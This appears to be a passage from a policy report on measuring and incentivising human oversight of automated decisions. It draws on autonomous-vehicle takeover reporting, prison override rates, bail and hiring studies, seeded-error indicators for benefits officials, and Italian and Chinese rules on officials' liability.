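As with the reactor operators, this argument rests on incentives, not on measurements of what drivers did. The DMV's own reason for dropping the reports was that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

The state approved the replacement on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies testing with a safety driver must now file monthly reports, and must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a relevant system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV wanted the data to reflect real performance problems and leave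 out "conservative safety practices". Under the DMV's adopted text, this reporting starts 120 days after the regulations take effect, which was 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval.

The main argument against the new rule is that companies classify their own events. Suppose a car drifts towards the cyclist and the driver takes over. The company can call this a system failure and report it, or it can decide that the car would have corrected itself, call the takeover a precaution and leave it out. Under the old rule, it had to report the takeover either way. If a company has 1,000 takeovers in a month, 100 of which were caused by failures, and it classifies half of those 100 as precautions, the state will see 50 events and have no total to compare them with.

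The regulations require companies to report a failure even if their simulations predict that it would have caused no harm. Companies must also give the time, place and cause of each failure, and the DMV can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before it. But that power applies to system failures, and takeovers classified as precautions never appear in the reports. The DMV can separately request information about incidents on public roads, but only if it already knows about them.

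Companies must also report hard braking, a new measure that leaves them less room for interpretation. The February proposal defined it as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A company can't relabel such an event as caution, but the measure would miss a failure that the driver corrected by steering.

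On balance the change looks like an improvement, because the temptation to protect the company's figures now comes after the drive. Under the old rule, the driver could protect them only by waiting to take over, in traffic, with a cyclist in front of her. Now she can take over freely, and someone in an office decides afterwards whether to report it. A dishonest classification can still keep a faulty system on the road, but unlike a late takeover, it can be corrected later if a regulator checks it against the car's recordings.

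### Target ranges for override rates

Reactor operators and safety drivers had reason to keep their counts low. American prisons have instead used a range, so that very low and very high override rates are both signs of trouble. A prison scores each new arrival on factors such as past violence and age, and the score determines a custody level, from minimum to maximum. Staff can override the score. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide funded by the US Justice Department's National Institute of Corrections, puts the general standard for these discretionary overrides at 5% to 15% of a prison's population. About half should raise the custody level and half lower it.

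A 2003 brief from the National Institute of Corrections recommended the same range of 5% to 15%, but James Austin wrote it too, so it isn't independent support. Both documents present the range as a professional standard, and neither calculates it from how often scores are wrong or how often staff can spot the errors. The brief also separates discretionary overrides from those that policy requires, such as a ban on placing certain prisoners in minimum security. An agency that counts both kinds together could have a high override rate even if its staff never used their own judgement.

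Hardyman and Austin explain that too many overrides can undermine the consistency that the scoring system exists to provide. They also say that staff who hardly ever override may not be using their professional judgement, and that some prisoners will then end up at the wrong level.

A high override rate can also mean that the tool is bad. Hardyman and Austin list high override rates among the problems that have led agencies to reassess their scoring systems. In Wisconsin, staff routinely overrode the risk rating when they reviewed prisoners' custody levels. The state used the same tool for men and women and had never formally tested whether it was reliable or predicted behaviour. Ordering staff to override less would have left these faults in place. The state has since begun to re-examine the system and develop separate tools for men and women.

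The rule that half of overrides should raise the level and half should lower it deserves similar caution. Tools developed on male prisoners tend to place women at too high a level. Staff who correct this will mostly override downwards, and a manager who insisted on an even split would be asking them to leave some errors uncorrected.

Evidence on whether overrides improve prediction comes mainly from assessments of whether people on probation or under similar supervision will reoffend. *An Examination of the Professional Override*, a study of a tool used in Ontario, found overrides in 15.4% of cases, of which 94.1% raised the person's risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Supporters argue that overrides improve prediction because officers can take account of the whole person, which a score can't. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling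 the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction*, a study of 259,571 people under US federal supervision, notes that a small but growing body of research suggests the opposite.

These results don't show that every override was a mistake. A higher risk level usually brings closer supervision, which may prevent an offence and so make a sound override look wrong. Closer supervision may also reveal more violations and so make a poor override look right. The studies also don't test prison custody levels, which are meant to predict escapes and misconduct inside.

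Even so, the Ontario figures are a good test of what a target range can detect. An override rate of 15.4% is barely outside the range, and an office could return to it by dropping one override in 38. The direction of the overrides is much more revealing than their rate. Blame avoidance would explain it, since mistaken leniency is the visible error here, as it is in bail decisions. Hardyman and Austin describe a similar fear of blame in prisons, where the outcry after a rare escape or violent act leads agencies to keep using factors that predict very little.

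A range of override rates taken from prisons would do real damage at the benefits agency. An official there with a sensitivity of 2 and the right threshold overrides 2.9% of claims, so she would have to override more to meet the standard. The table shows the results if she lowers her threshold to do this.

| Overrides in 10,000 claims | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
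| 292 (right threshold) | 134 | 158 | 2,134 |
| 500 (bottom of the range) | 171 | 329 | 2,277 |
| 1,500 (top of the range) | 242 | 1,258 | 4,354 |

An auditor would pass her at either 500 or 1,500 overrides, but at 1,500 her supervision would be much worse than no supervision, which would cost 3,000. She could also reach 500 without reading more carefully, by overriding another 208 claims at random. That would cost about 2,710.

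The upper limit does the most harm when the software fails badly. If it decides 3,000 of 10,000 claims wrongly, the good team described at the start overrides 2,700 of them and leaves 600 errors. A limit of 15% would allow only 1,500 overrides, which would leave 1,500 errors even if every override were right.

### Using a count without making it a target

A target does little harm when the easiest way to improve the number is to do the job better. The NRC has such a target for emergency drills. It scores plants on how often their staff correctly classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action, and it expects a success rate of at least 90%. A plant with a falling score can raise it by holding more drills. Some NRC staff worried at first that this would make the score less meaningful, but the agency came to see it as an advantage because it wanted plants to practice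 more. It still had to add a second indicator, the share of emergency staff who take part in drills, because a plant could otherwise have raised its score by coaching one small team.

Override counts fail this test because an official can change hers just by clicking differently. They are also a poor way to compare individuals. An official who handles 500 claims with the right threshold will override about 15 on average, but chance alone will often produce anything from 7 to 22, so two equally good officials could differ threefold. The indicator the NRC piloted guarded against this problem. It would have shown no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in a year, because a single shutdown could then have pushed the reactor over the limit.

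A count of interventions is better used as a reason to review some files. A manager can learn more from changes over time than from the level, since the right level depends on an error rate she doesn't know. She should look at whole offices, where chance matters less, and count overrides of refusals and overrides of grants separately, so that a fall in one doesn't hide a surge in the other. She should also include holds and escalations, or officials may seem to intervene less when they have only switched methods.

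The count should also stay out of individual appraisals. Officials who expect a reprimand for an unusual number of overrides will keep their numbers normal, and the manager will no longer be able to use the count to spot problems. When overrides jump from 292 to 421, she should read a sample of the new ones before asking anyone to explain themselves. If the sample contains several errors of the same kind, she should call the supplier.

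## Indicators that tell good interventions from bad ones

Reading a sample of overrides shows whether they were right, which counting them cannot do. A positive indicator makes this kind of check a regular performance measure. It credits good supervision instead of only penalising failures, so an official who catches an error can cite that at her appraisal. The benefits agency could use six such indicators.

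| Indicator | Formula | Data the agency needs | How an official could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | seeded errors corrected / seeded errors shown | Realistic errors with known answers | Override everything, or learn to recognise the seeds |
| Clean cases left alone | clean test cases accepted / clean test cases shown | Cases already confirmed as correct | Accept everything |
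| Overrides upheld | overrides the reviewer agrees with / overrides reviewed | Blind review of a random sample of overrides | Override only the most blatant errors |
| Acceptances upheld | acceptances the reviewer agrees with / acceptances reviewed | Blind review of a random sample of acceptances | Pass every doubtful claim to a colleague |
| Time to intervention | median time from a visible warning sign to the first intervention, over all files with a sign | Time stamps and a fixed list of warning signs | Hold every file at once, unread |
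| Reports that lead to a repair | reports that led to a repair / reports investigated | A log that links each report to its result | Report only certain faults, or split one fault into several reports |

In a blind review, the reviewer decides the claim from the file alone, without seeing the software's recommendation or the official's name or decision. The agency should mix overrides with acceptances, because a reviewer who knows that every file is an override may look for reasons to doubt the official's decision.

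Reviewers make mistakes too, and when they check acceptances, their mistakes can outnumber the real errors they find. Team C accepted 9,600 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. If reviewers checked all of them and misjudged 3% of each kind, they would fault 288 correct acceptances and 97 wrong ones, so about three quarters of the faults they reported would be mistaken. A second reviewer should therefore check every disagreement before it counts against anyone.

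The time to intervention has to include the files on which the official never acted. Suppose ten files contain a warning sign and she acts on four of them, each within a day. Her average reaction time is at most one day, but the median over all ten files is "never". Even when every file is counted, speed is a poor basis for rewards. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* leaves time out of its scores because a person who passes on the AI's output unread will always be the fastest.

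Reports that lead to a repair deserve credit because one repair can prevent more harm than many catches. Suppose a single fault causes 50 of the software's 300 errors in 10,000 claims, and each error does 10 units of harm. An official who catches half of those 50 errors prevents 250 units of harm. If her report leads the supplier to repair the fault, she prevents all 500, and nobody has to check for it again. But the repair leaves her with fewer errors to catch, so an agency that rewards only the number of catches gives her a reason not to report the fault.

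### Scoring catches and false alarms together

The first two indicators are useful only together, because an official could score perfectly on one by overriding every decision and on the other by accepting every decision.

Tests with planted errors often leave out cases without errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for AI reviewers to find. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but Litvak did not measure how often they objected to something correct. The best system may have been better at recognizing errors, or it may only have objected more often. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. An agency that plants only wrong figures would not learn whether its officials notice a missing document.

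People don't necessarily share LLM judges' blind spot for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues that planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and had physicians review them. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. A benefits agency should find out what its best officials can catch before it sets a target.

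To combine the two rates, the agency needs to decide how many catches a false alarm cancels. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a team corrects and FA the share of correct outputs that it spoils. Without supervision, the 300 errors in 10,000 claims do 3,000 units of harm. Catches remove 3,000 × H of this, and wrongful overrides add 3 × 9,700 × FA. Dividing by 3,000 gives

share of harm removed = H − 9.7 × FA

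Each extra percentage point of false alarms therefore cancels 9.7 points of catches. The same number is also the likelihood ratio that justifies an override, because both come from the same costs and error rate. A team that accepts every decision scores 0%, and one that overrides every decision scores −870%.

This score falls when officials can't recognise errors and also when they have the wrong threshold. Sensitivity separates the two causes:

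d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The formula breaks down at 0% and 100%, which are common results in short tests. The usual correction adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors shown, so an official who catches ten out of ten counts as catching 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The agency corrects false alarms in the same way.

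The choice of clean cases matters as much as the choice of seeds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends using true but surprising statements as clean cases. For the benefits agency, one might be a claimant whose income really did fall to zero in one month. An official who overrides whatever looks odd would get this case wrong.

### When nobody sees the other outcome

Unlike seeded errors, real decisions often have no known correct answer. Nobody can check how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, or whether someone refused a place on a training course would have found a job by taking it. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision being evaluated also determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

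Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court or commit an offence, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, nine of whom misbehaved. The judge detained the other ten, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate would be 11% if all ten had behaved well, which is better than the judge's, but 24% if all ten had misbehaved, which is worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the comparison is even harder when the judge saw things that are missing from the algorithm's data, because the people she released may then differ from those she detained in ways that no record shows.

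Randomly assigning cases to judges makes it possible to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. All judges then see similar defendants on average, so a judge who releases almost everyone also releases people like those her stricter colleagues detain, and their behavior can be observed.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this idea to 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Shift schedules determined which of 62 judges heard each case, so assignment was close to random. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 54% of those to detain. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%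 if judges had released everyone. Repeating the calculation for defendants below each risk score showed what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions, at any release rate.

At the same release rates, misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than random choice, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Without random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

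The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, so override rates would not have identified them, and neither would years of experience. The weaker judges reacted more strongly to hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in accuracy. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, whereas the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

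The method compares judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so it measures how well a judge tells risky defendants from safe ones but not whether she releases too many or too few. It also relies on extrapolating a line beyond most of the data, although several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

An earlier study of hiring had less random variation to work with. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs a test and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whomever they liked. For each hire, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant passed over, then divided the total by the largest number possible. If three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, she has passed over two greens for one yellow, which makes two exceptions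 out of a possible six, or 33%.

The data covered 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after testing began. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time, in a job where half of new workers left within about three months. Where the firms recorded output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output, which is evidence against the possibility that these managers were choosing productive people who were likely to leave.

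Hoffman and colleagues could also observe some of the missing outcomes, because some applicants whom managers passed over were hired by the same firm in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens also appeared to stay longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too noisy to be conclusive. The study has two weaknesses. Firms didn't assign applicants to managers at random, and the data show hires but not offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would seem to have made exceptions.

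More exceptions were associated with worse hires in those firms, but the bail judges who overrode more often did not make worse decisions. An agency can't assume that either pattern holds for its own officials, so it has to check.

### Newer evidence from public agencies

The closest setting to a benefits agency is the Swedish Public Employment Service. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applied the bail method to 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about jobseekers in 2022. An algorithm recommended either a support programme or an independent job search. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so their assignment to caseworkers was again close to random.

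If support goes to those who need it most, the people left to search alone should find work easily. Their employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower when caseworkers decided who got support than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm was only modestly better than chance. The agency put its accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification.

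Yet Rambjer doubts that poor prediction explains the whole gap. For one type of recommendation, caseworkers had to record why they departed from it. Those who wrote that a jobseeker had good prospects predicted better than chance. Some of the other departures therefore probably served different goals, such as giving a place to the person who would gain most from it. An indicator that measures only one goal will count such decisions as mistakes.

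Some officials do improve on the software. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in which workers could consult a risk score for a random subset of 4,681 child-protection referrals. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose workers could see the score, although the workers investigated no more families overall and did not simply follow the score. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigates the family, so this measure largely avoids the selective-labels problem. The workers probably also outperformed the algorithm alone, but that comparison is an estimate because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, in which there were fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors received a score and kept their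 discretion.

One likely reason for the difference is the information each group had. The child-protection workers discussed each family in teams of about five and knew things the score left out. The bail judges mostly decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearings lasted under five minutes.

The benefits agency has an easier task than a court when the question is whether a claimant met the rules, because someone can investigate that afterwards even if the agency refused the claim. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes how American unemployment insurance already does this. Trained investigators rework samples of both paid and denied claims, and record the cause of each error and who was responsible. The department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* explains that states draw the denied claims at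 random every week from three separate groups, according to the reason for denial, so a common type of refusal can't crowd a rare one out of the sample.

Appeals are no substitute, because they reveal errors only among claimants who knew how to appeal and had the energy to do it.

### Forecast value added

Companies have long asked a similar question about managers who adjust computer-generated sales forecasts. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes forecast value added, the change in accuracy that one step of the forecasting process produces. For each product and week, the company records the computer's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales. It also calculates a naive forecast, usually by assuming that sales will stay the same as last time.

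In Gilliland's example, the naive forecast is off by 50% on average, the computer's by 40% and the managers' final version by 42%, so the software improved accuracy by ten points and the managers then reduced it by two. At the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the software improved accuracy by five points and the managers reduced it by two.

The mattress maker Tempur-Pedic had required its salespeople to adjust every forecast, so they made some changes only to meet the requirement. The company dropped the requirement and used the measure to challenge them to beat the computer's forecasts instead, which reduced frivolous changes.

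Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. A single average would have hidden this difference. The researchers found little sign that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

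The share of harm removed is the agency's version of forecast value added. It compares what the officials achieved with what the software would have achieved alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) makes the same split in a formal model, where the result equals the outcome of following every recommendation plus the gain or loss from people's departures. Companies get sales figures every week, but the agency has to pay for reviews and seeded cases to get its correct answers.

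### How many errors it takes to judge one official

An official who handles 100 claims a month meets about 18 errors in six months if the software gets 3% wrong. If she would catch 70% of errors in the long run, the standard error of her measured rate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 18) = 0.108

or about 11 percentage points. Her score could easily be anything from 49% to 91%. In an office of 20 equally good officials, the best would typically score about 90% and the worst about 50%, and a manager who rewarded one and retrained the other would be responding to luck.

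Adding 20 seeded errors a month gives her 120 in six months and cuts the standard error to about 4 points. But one file in six would then be false, which would take nearly seven hours a month, and errors would be so common that she might behave quite differently from usual.

A team of ten can reach the same 120 seeded errors with only two per official a month, which is the main reason to score teams. If the standard is to catch 70% of errors, an agency needs about 44 seeded errors to have an 80% chance of detecting an official or team that catches only half. At two per official a month, that takes nearly two years for one official and just over two months for the team. Detecting a catch rate of 60% takes about 170 seeded errors, more than most agencies could show one official before the software changed.

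Blind review of overrides has the same limit. An official with the right threshold and a sensitivity of 2 makes about 18 overrides in six months, so the share that reviewers uphold has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The bail study averaged over 600 cases per judge, and its estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to use.

Team scores weaken individual incentives, because an official who shares the credit with nine colleagues gains less from her own care. To reduce this problem, the agency can show each official her own results privately, as feedback, and look into extreme results. An official who normally catches 70% of seeds would catch three or fewer out of 12 only about once in 600 tries, so such a score justifies talking to her, but not yet reprimanding her. Individual scores make more sense in jobs like baggage screening, where a test image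 takes seconds and each person can see hundreds.

### What the EDPS asks agencies to measure

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* from 2026 asks EU institutions to define performance indicators for oversight, and gives "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as examples. It also asks them to:

- measure operators' average reaction time
- inject anomalies regularly and record how accurately and quickly operators respond
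- document how often operators agree with each other
- record and analyse every override
- audit a defined share of decision logs, for example 10%, covering different kinds of outcome
- test periodically how operators decide without the system

Together these would give an agency most of the data for the six indicators. The test without the system is especially useful because it shows whether officials can still judge a claim on their own.

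However, the EDPS doesn't give formulas, targets or the number of anomalies needed, and it doesn't ask for a measure of false alarms. "Error detection rate" could mean the share of the software's errors that officials corrected, which is 20% for Team A and 80% for Team B. It could also mean the share of overrides that found an error, which is 60% for Team A and 27% for Team B. Two agencies could therefore both report an "error detection rate" but rank the same teams in opposite orders.

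The gaps are understandable because the list is a self-assessment aid for institutions with very different systems, and the EDPS warns against treating it as a formal test of compliance. But an agency should settle the definitions before it collects any figures, because afterwards each manager will prefer whichever definition makes her team look good.

### A scorecard for the benefits agency

The table applies the measures to the four teams that each handled 10,000 claims. It assumes that reviewers are always right and that seeded errors are exactly as hard to spot as real ones.

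| Measure | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 20% | 80% | 67% | 3% |
| Correct outputs left alone | 99.6% | 93.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Overrides upheld | 60% | 27% | 67% | 3% |
| Acceptances upheld | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Share of harm removed | 16% | 14% | 57% | −26% |

Each of the first four rows would mislead a manager who read it alone. Team B has the highest share of errors caught and of acceptances upheld, and Team A leaves the most correct outputs alone. Every team has a high share of acceptances upheld because the software is right 97% of the time, and a team that accepted everything would match Team D's 97.0%.

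Teams A and B remove almost the same share of harm, but they need different remedies. If Team B kept its present sensitivity and moved to the best threshold, the signal detection model predicts that it would remove 42% of the harm instead of 14%. Its manager should find out what the officials are afraid of and bring their penalties back into proportion. The same change would raise Team A's share only from 16% to 21%, because its officials aren't finding the evidence. They need more time for each file or a better reason to open it.

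The agency can't observe these figures, so it has to estimate them from tests and samples. For every 10,000 claims, it could use 200 seeded errors, 100 clean test cases, and blind reviews of 100 overrides and 300 acceptances. At 20 minutes a file, this would take about 233 hours, or 7% of the time needed for the claims.

Some of the samples give more precise estimates than others. Reviewing 100 of Team C's 300 overrides would estimate its wrongful overrides at 100, give or take 12, while reviewing 300 of its acceptances would estimate its missed errors at 100, give or take 57. The agency should therefore use seeds to measure catches and reviewed overrides to measure false alarms. Reviewed acceptances are mainly useful for finding kinds of error that nobody thought to seed, and clean test cases are mainly useful for checking how officials treat claims that look odd but are right.

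Time to intervention and fault reports that lead to a repair should appear below the table, without targets. A manager can use them to ask why warnings go unanswered in one office, or why nobody there has reported a fault all year.

Team D's sensitivity is zero, so changing the threshold would not make its officials' overrides useful. The officials should send doubtful claims to another team instead of overriding decisions on their own, until their manager finds out how they have been choosing which ones to override.

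## What the official should answer for and what the agency should

Team D's score shows that its officials chose their overrides no better than chance, but it doesn't show whether any of them did something wrong. They may have ignored the files, or their manager may have given them no time to open one. An official found at fault can lose money or a job, so the finding needs evidence of what that person knew and could have done in the particular case.

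### Evidence she never looked for and evidence she set aside

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of wrongly following a system. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, she has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. An official at the benefits agency would show weak bias if she never opened the file containing an employer's letter that contradicts a refusal, and strong bias if she read the letter and still let the refusal stand. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak bias with negligence and argue that strong bias compromises the official's duty to exercise her own judgement.

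The second failure is harder to judge. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with an AI's help. In 67 of them, the expert adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. The paper counts the 38 as strong automation bias, but they are poor evidence of personal fault, because the experts could not tell when they switched whether the change would help or hurt.

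The threshold for overriding gives a fairer test. If an official saw that a signature was missing and accepted the output, she was right, because the chance of error was only about 6%. If she accepted it after reading documents that implied an 80% chance of error, she was clearly at fault even if the software turned out to be right, because accepting had an expected harm of 8 and overriding 0.6. Between these cases, an agency should leave room for honest disagreement. With a conflicting tax record, the chance of error is 27% and the threshold is 23%, a difference too small to justify a reprimand. A negative list gives a clearer test for the claims it covers, because the official is at fault if she omits the listed act.

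The same test applies to overrides. An official can be at fault for replacing a correct output without opening the file, or despite documents that plainly support it.

Some officials follow a system they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risks. They attribute this to institutional incentives rather than automation bias. An official who follows the software for this reason still makes a bad decision, but her superiors share the fault if they question only those who disagree with it.

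### Authority, time, information and competence

An official can be at fault only for failing to do something she could have done. She needs the authority to change the output, enough time to check it, access to the relevant information, and the competence to understand it. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly treat evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise of the role could recognise it as contradictory. They exclude evidence that design or workload makes unreasonably hard to reach.

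Suppose an official must clear 90 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. She has time to check at most 22 of them properly. She isn't at fault merely for not checking the other 68, but she might be at fault for her choice of the 22 if she spent the day on easy files while a family's eviction case waited.

The other conditions work similarly. The Zhuhai officers had no authority to set a lower fine, because they could issue fines only through a platform fixed at the maximum. An official who sees last year's tax figures labelled as this year's lacks information. One who has never learned to read a self-employed person's accounts lacks competence, and whoever assigned her claims from self-employed people should answer for that.

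When a condition is missing, the official's duty changes but doesn't always disappear. If she can't correct an output, she can usually still report it. The official with 90 claims a day should tell her manager in writing that the quota leaves time to check only a quarter of them, so that the manager can't later claim not to have known.

### Italy's protection for officials who act

Even a careful official may hesitate if she thinks a court could later call her careless. Italians call this "fear of signing". Italian officials may have to repay public money lost through their intentional or grossly negligent conduct, in cases heard by a specialised court, the Court of Auditors. Battini and Decarolis (2019) cite a survey of almost 1,500 public employees, most of whom considered defensive administration a real problem. Decarolis (2020), in *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva*, surveyed 538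 procurement officials, who reported that between 30% and 50% of decisions were defensive. Both surveys measure what officials believe, which is relevant because their fear depends on those beliefs.

In July 2020, Italy's government limited officials' liability for their acts to damage they had intended. Officials remained liable for gross negligence if they caused damage by omission or inertia. *Sentenza 132/2024* (2024), a ruling by the constitutional court (Corte costituzionale), explains that the government wanted officials to run a greater risk by doing nothing than by acting.

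The case behind the ruling shows how awkward the line between acts and omissions can be. Prosecutors alleged that a cashier in the Carabinieri, a military police force, had cashed 78 unauthorised cheques over more than ten years, leaving a shortfall of about €2.4 million. They also pursued officers who had countersigned cheques on trust and officers who had failed to check the accounts. Because countersigning is an act, the protection covered grossly negligent signatures on the last nine cheques, which dated from after July 2020. It did not cover a failure to check the accounts in the same months, so an officer who signed without checking was better protected than one who neither checked nor signed.

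The judges upheld the protection because it was temporary and responded first to the economic crisis after the pandemic and then to the deadlines of an EU-funded recovery plan. They ruled out permanently limiting liability to intentional damage, since gross negligence would then go undeterred and the public would bear almost all the risk. They observed that no rule can avoid both too much deterrence and too little, so legislators must decide which danger to accept. The reforms they suggested included a clearer definition of gross negligence, a cap on what officials pay, and insurance.

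Parliament adopted versions of all three in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026). Gross negligence now means a manifest breach of the law, a misreading of the facts, or asserting or denying a fact when the file indisputably shows the opposite. Relying on prevailing case law or a competent authority's opinion isn't gross negligence. Unless the official intended the damage or profited from it illegally, she pays at most 30% of it or twice her annual pay, whichever is less. The court must also consider how far the agency contributed to its own loss. Anyone who takes a post managing public money must first buy insurance.

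Commentators describe the result in opposite ways. Vigili del Fuoco (2026), published by the national fire service, describes the law as reintroducing liability for gross negligence. L'Indipendente's *Corte dei Conti, la riforma è legge* (2025) reports that the law makes the protection permanent. The first description is legally more accurate, but the cap leaves at least 70% of the damage with the public. The Court of Auditors (Corte dei conti) has challenged the cap by referring it to the constitutional court in *Ordinanza n. 9/2026* (2026). In that case, a health authority had paid €1.35 million after a patient was left paralysed, and a lower court had ordered one doctor to repay €945,000. Under the 30% limit, he would owe at most €405,000.

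The 2026 law also lets public bodies ask the Court of Auditors for an opinion on certain accounting questions before they act. An official who follows the opinion can't be found grossly negligent. If the court doesn't reply within 30 days, the law treats it as agreeing with the body's proposal. Foà (2026), in *La riforma della Corte dei conti e della responsabilità amministrativa*, asks whether the reform makes the judge a joint administrator. A more basic problem is that the court's silence protects an official as much as a considered answer does, even though nobody may have checked the proposal.

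There is little evidence that giving officials more protection when they act made them bolder. ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority, found that the time taken to award public contracts fell in Italy, France, Germany and Spain between 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, and fell most in Italy. ANAC suggests that explicit deadlines and officials' liability for missing them may explain the difference. The same 2020 decree introduced both those deadlines and the protection, so the figures can't separate their effects.

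It is unclear whether a more precise definition of fault will change how officials decide. *Accountable for What?* reports two experiments that varied how specific the standards were that participants were held to. More specific standards did not make decisions more impartial, and the evidence that general standards increased effort was only tentative. A precise definition may still be fairer to the accused official, which is a good enough reason to have one.

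### Protecting both choices

A rule that protects an overseer from penalties for acts but not for omissions could push her towards overriding. Suppose her penalties are 3 for a wrongful override and 10 for a missed error, and the software's decision takes effect unless she stops it, so that overriding is an act and accepting is an omission. The table shows what happens if protection removes nine tenths of a penalty.

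| Protection | Penalty for a wrongful override | Penalty for a missed error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Acts only | 0.3 | 10 | 2.9% |
| Acts and omissions | 0.3 | 1 | 23% |

If the official is protected only for her acts, her threshold for overriding is below the software's 3% error rate, so her safest course is to override the software on every claim without reading any of them. Protecting acts and omissions equally keeps the threshold at 23%.

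The effect depends on whether the agency's system makes the official click "accept". If it does, accepting is probably an act too, like countersigning a cheque, and protection for acts would cover a careless acceptance and a careless override equally. It would not cover an official who holds a claim too long, so she would have a reason to decide quickly instead of finding out more. That incentive fits Italy's aim of speeding up public works, but a benefits agency needs its officials to hold some claims.

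The smaller penalties under equal protection also give the official less reason to do any work. An agency should therefore protect her if she carried out the required check and reached a defensible conclusion, whether she accepted or overrode the output. It should penalize her if she skipped the check, even if the output was right. If a check takes 1 unit of effort and reviewers examine 5% of files, the penalty must exceed 20 units to outweigh, on average, the effort saved by skipping.

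### Good-faith errors in China

China's rules on excusing officials' mistakes also aim to overcome inaction. They are based on the "three distinctions" Xi Jinping set out in 2016. These separate mistakes made through inexperience in reform from knowing violations, experiments in areas without clear rules from conduct that continues after a ban, and unintended errors in promoting development from wrongdoing for private gain. In May 2018, the Communist Party's central leadership told party bodies to weigh the official's motives and circumstances, the procedure followed, the nature and consequences of the error, and any effort to repair the damage.

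Erik Wang's *Frightened Mandarins* (2022) found that anti-corruption investigations made local officials less active in developing land. That explains why the leadership wanted to reassure officials, but it doesn't show that the reassurance worked. Officials still had reason to be cautious, because someone else weighs the six factors afterwards, and one of them is how bad the outcome was.

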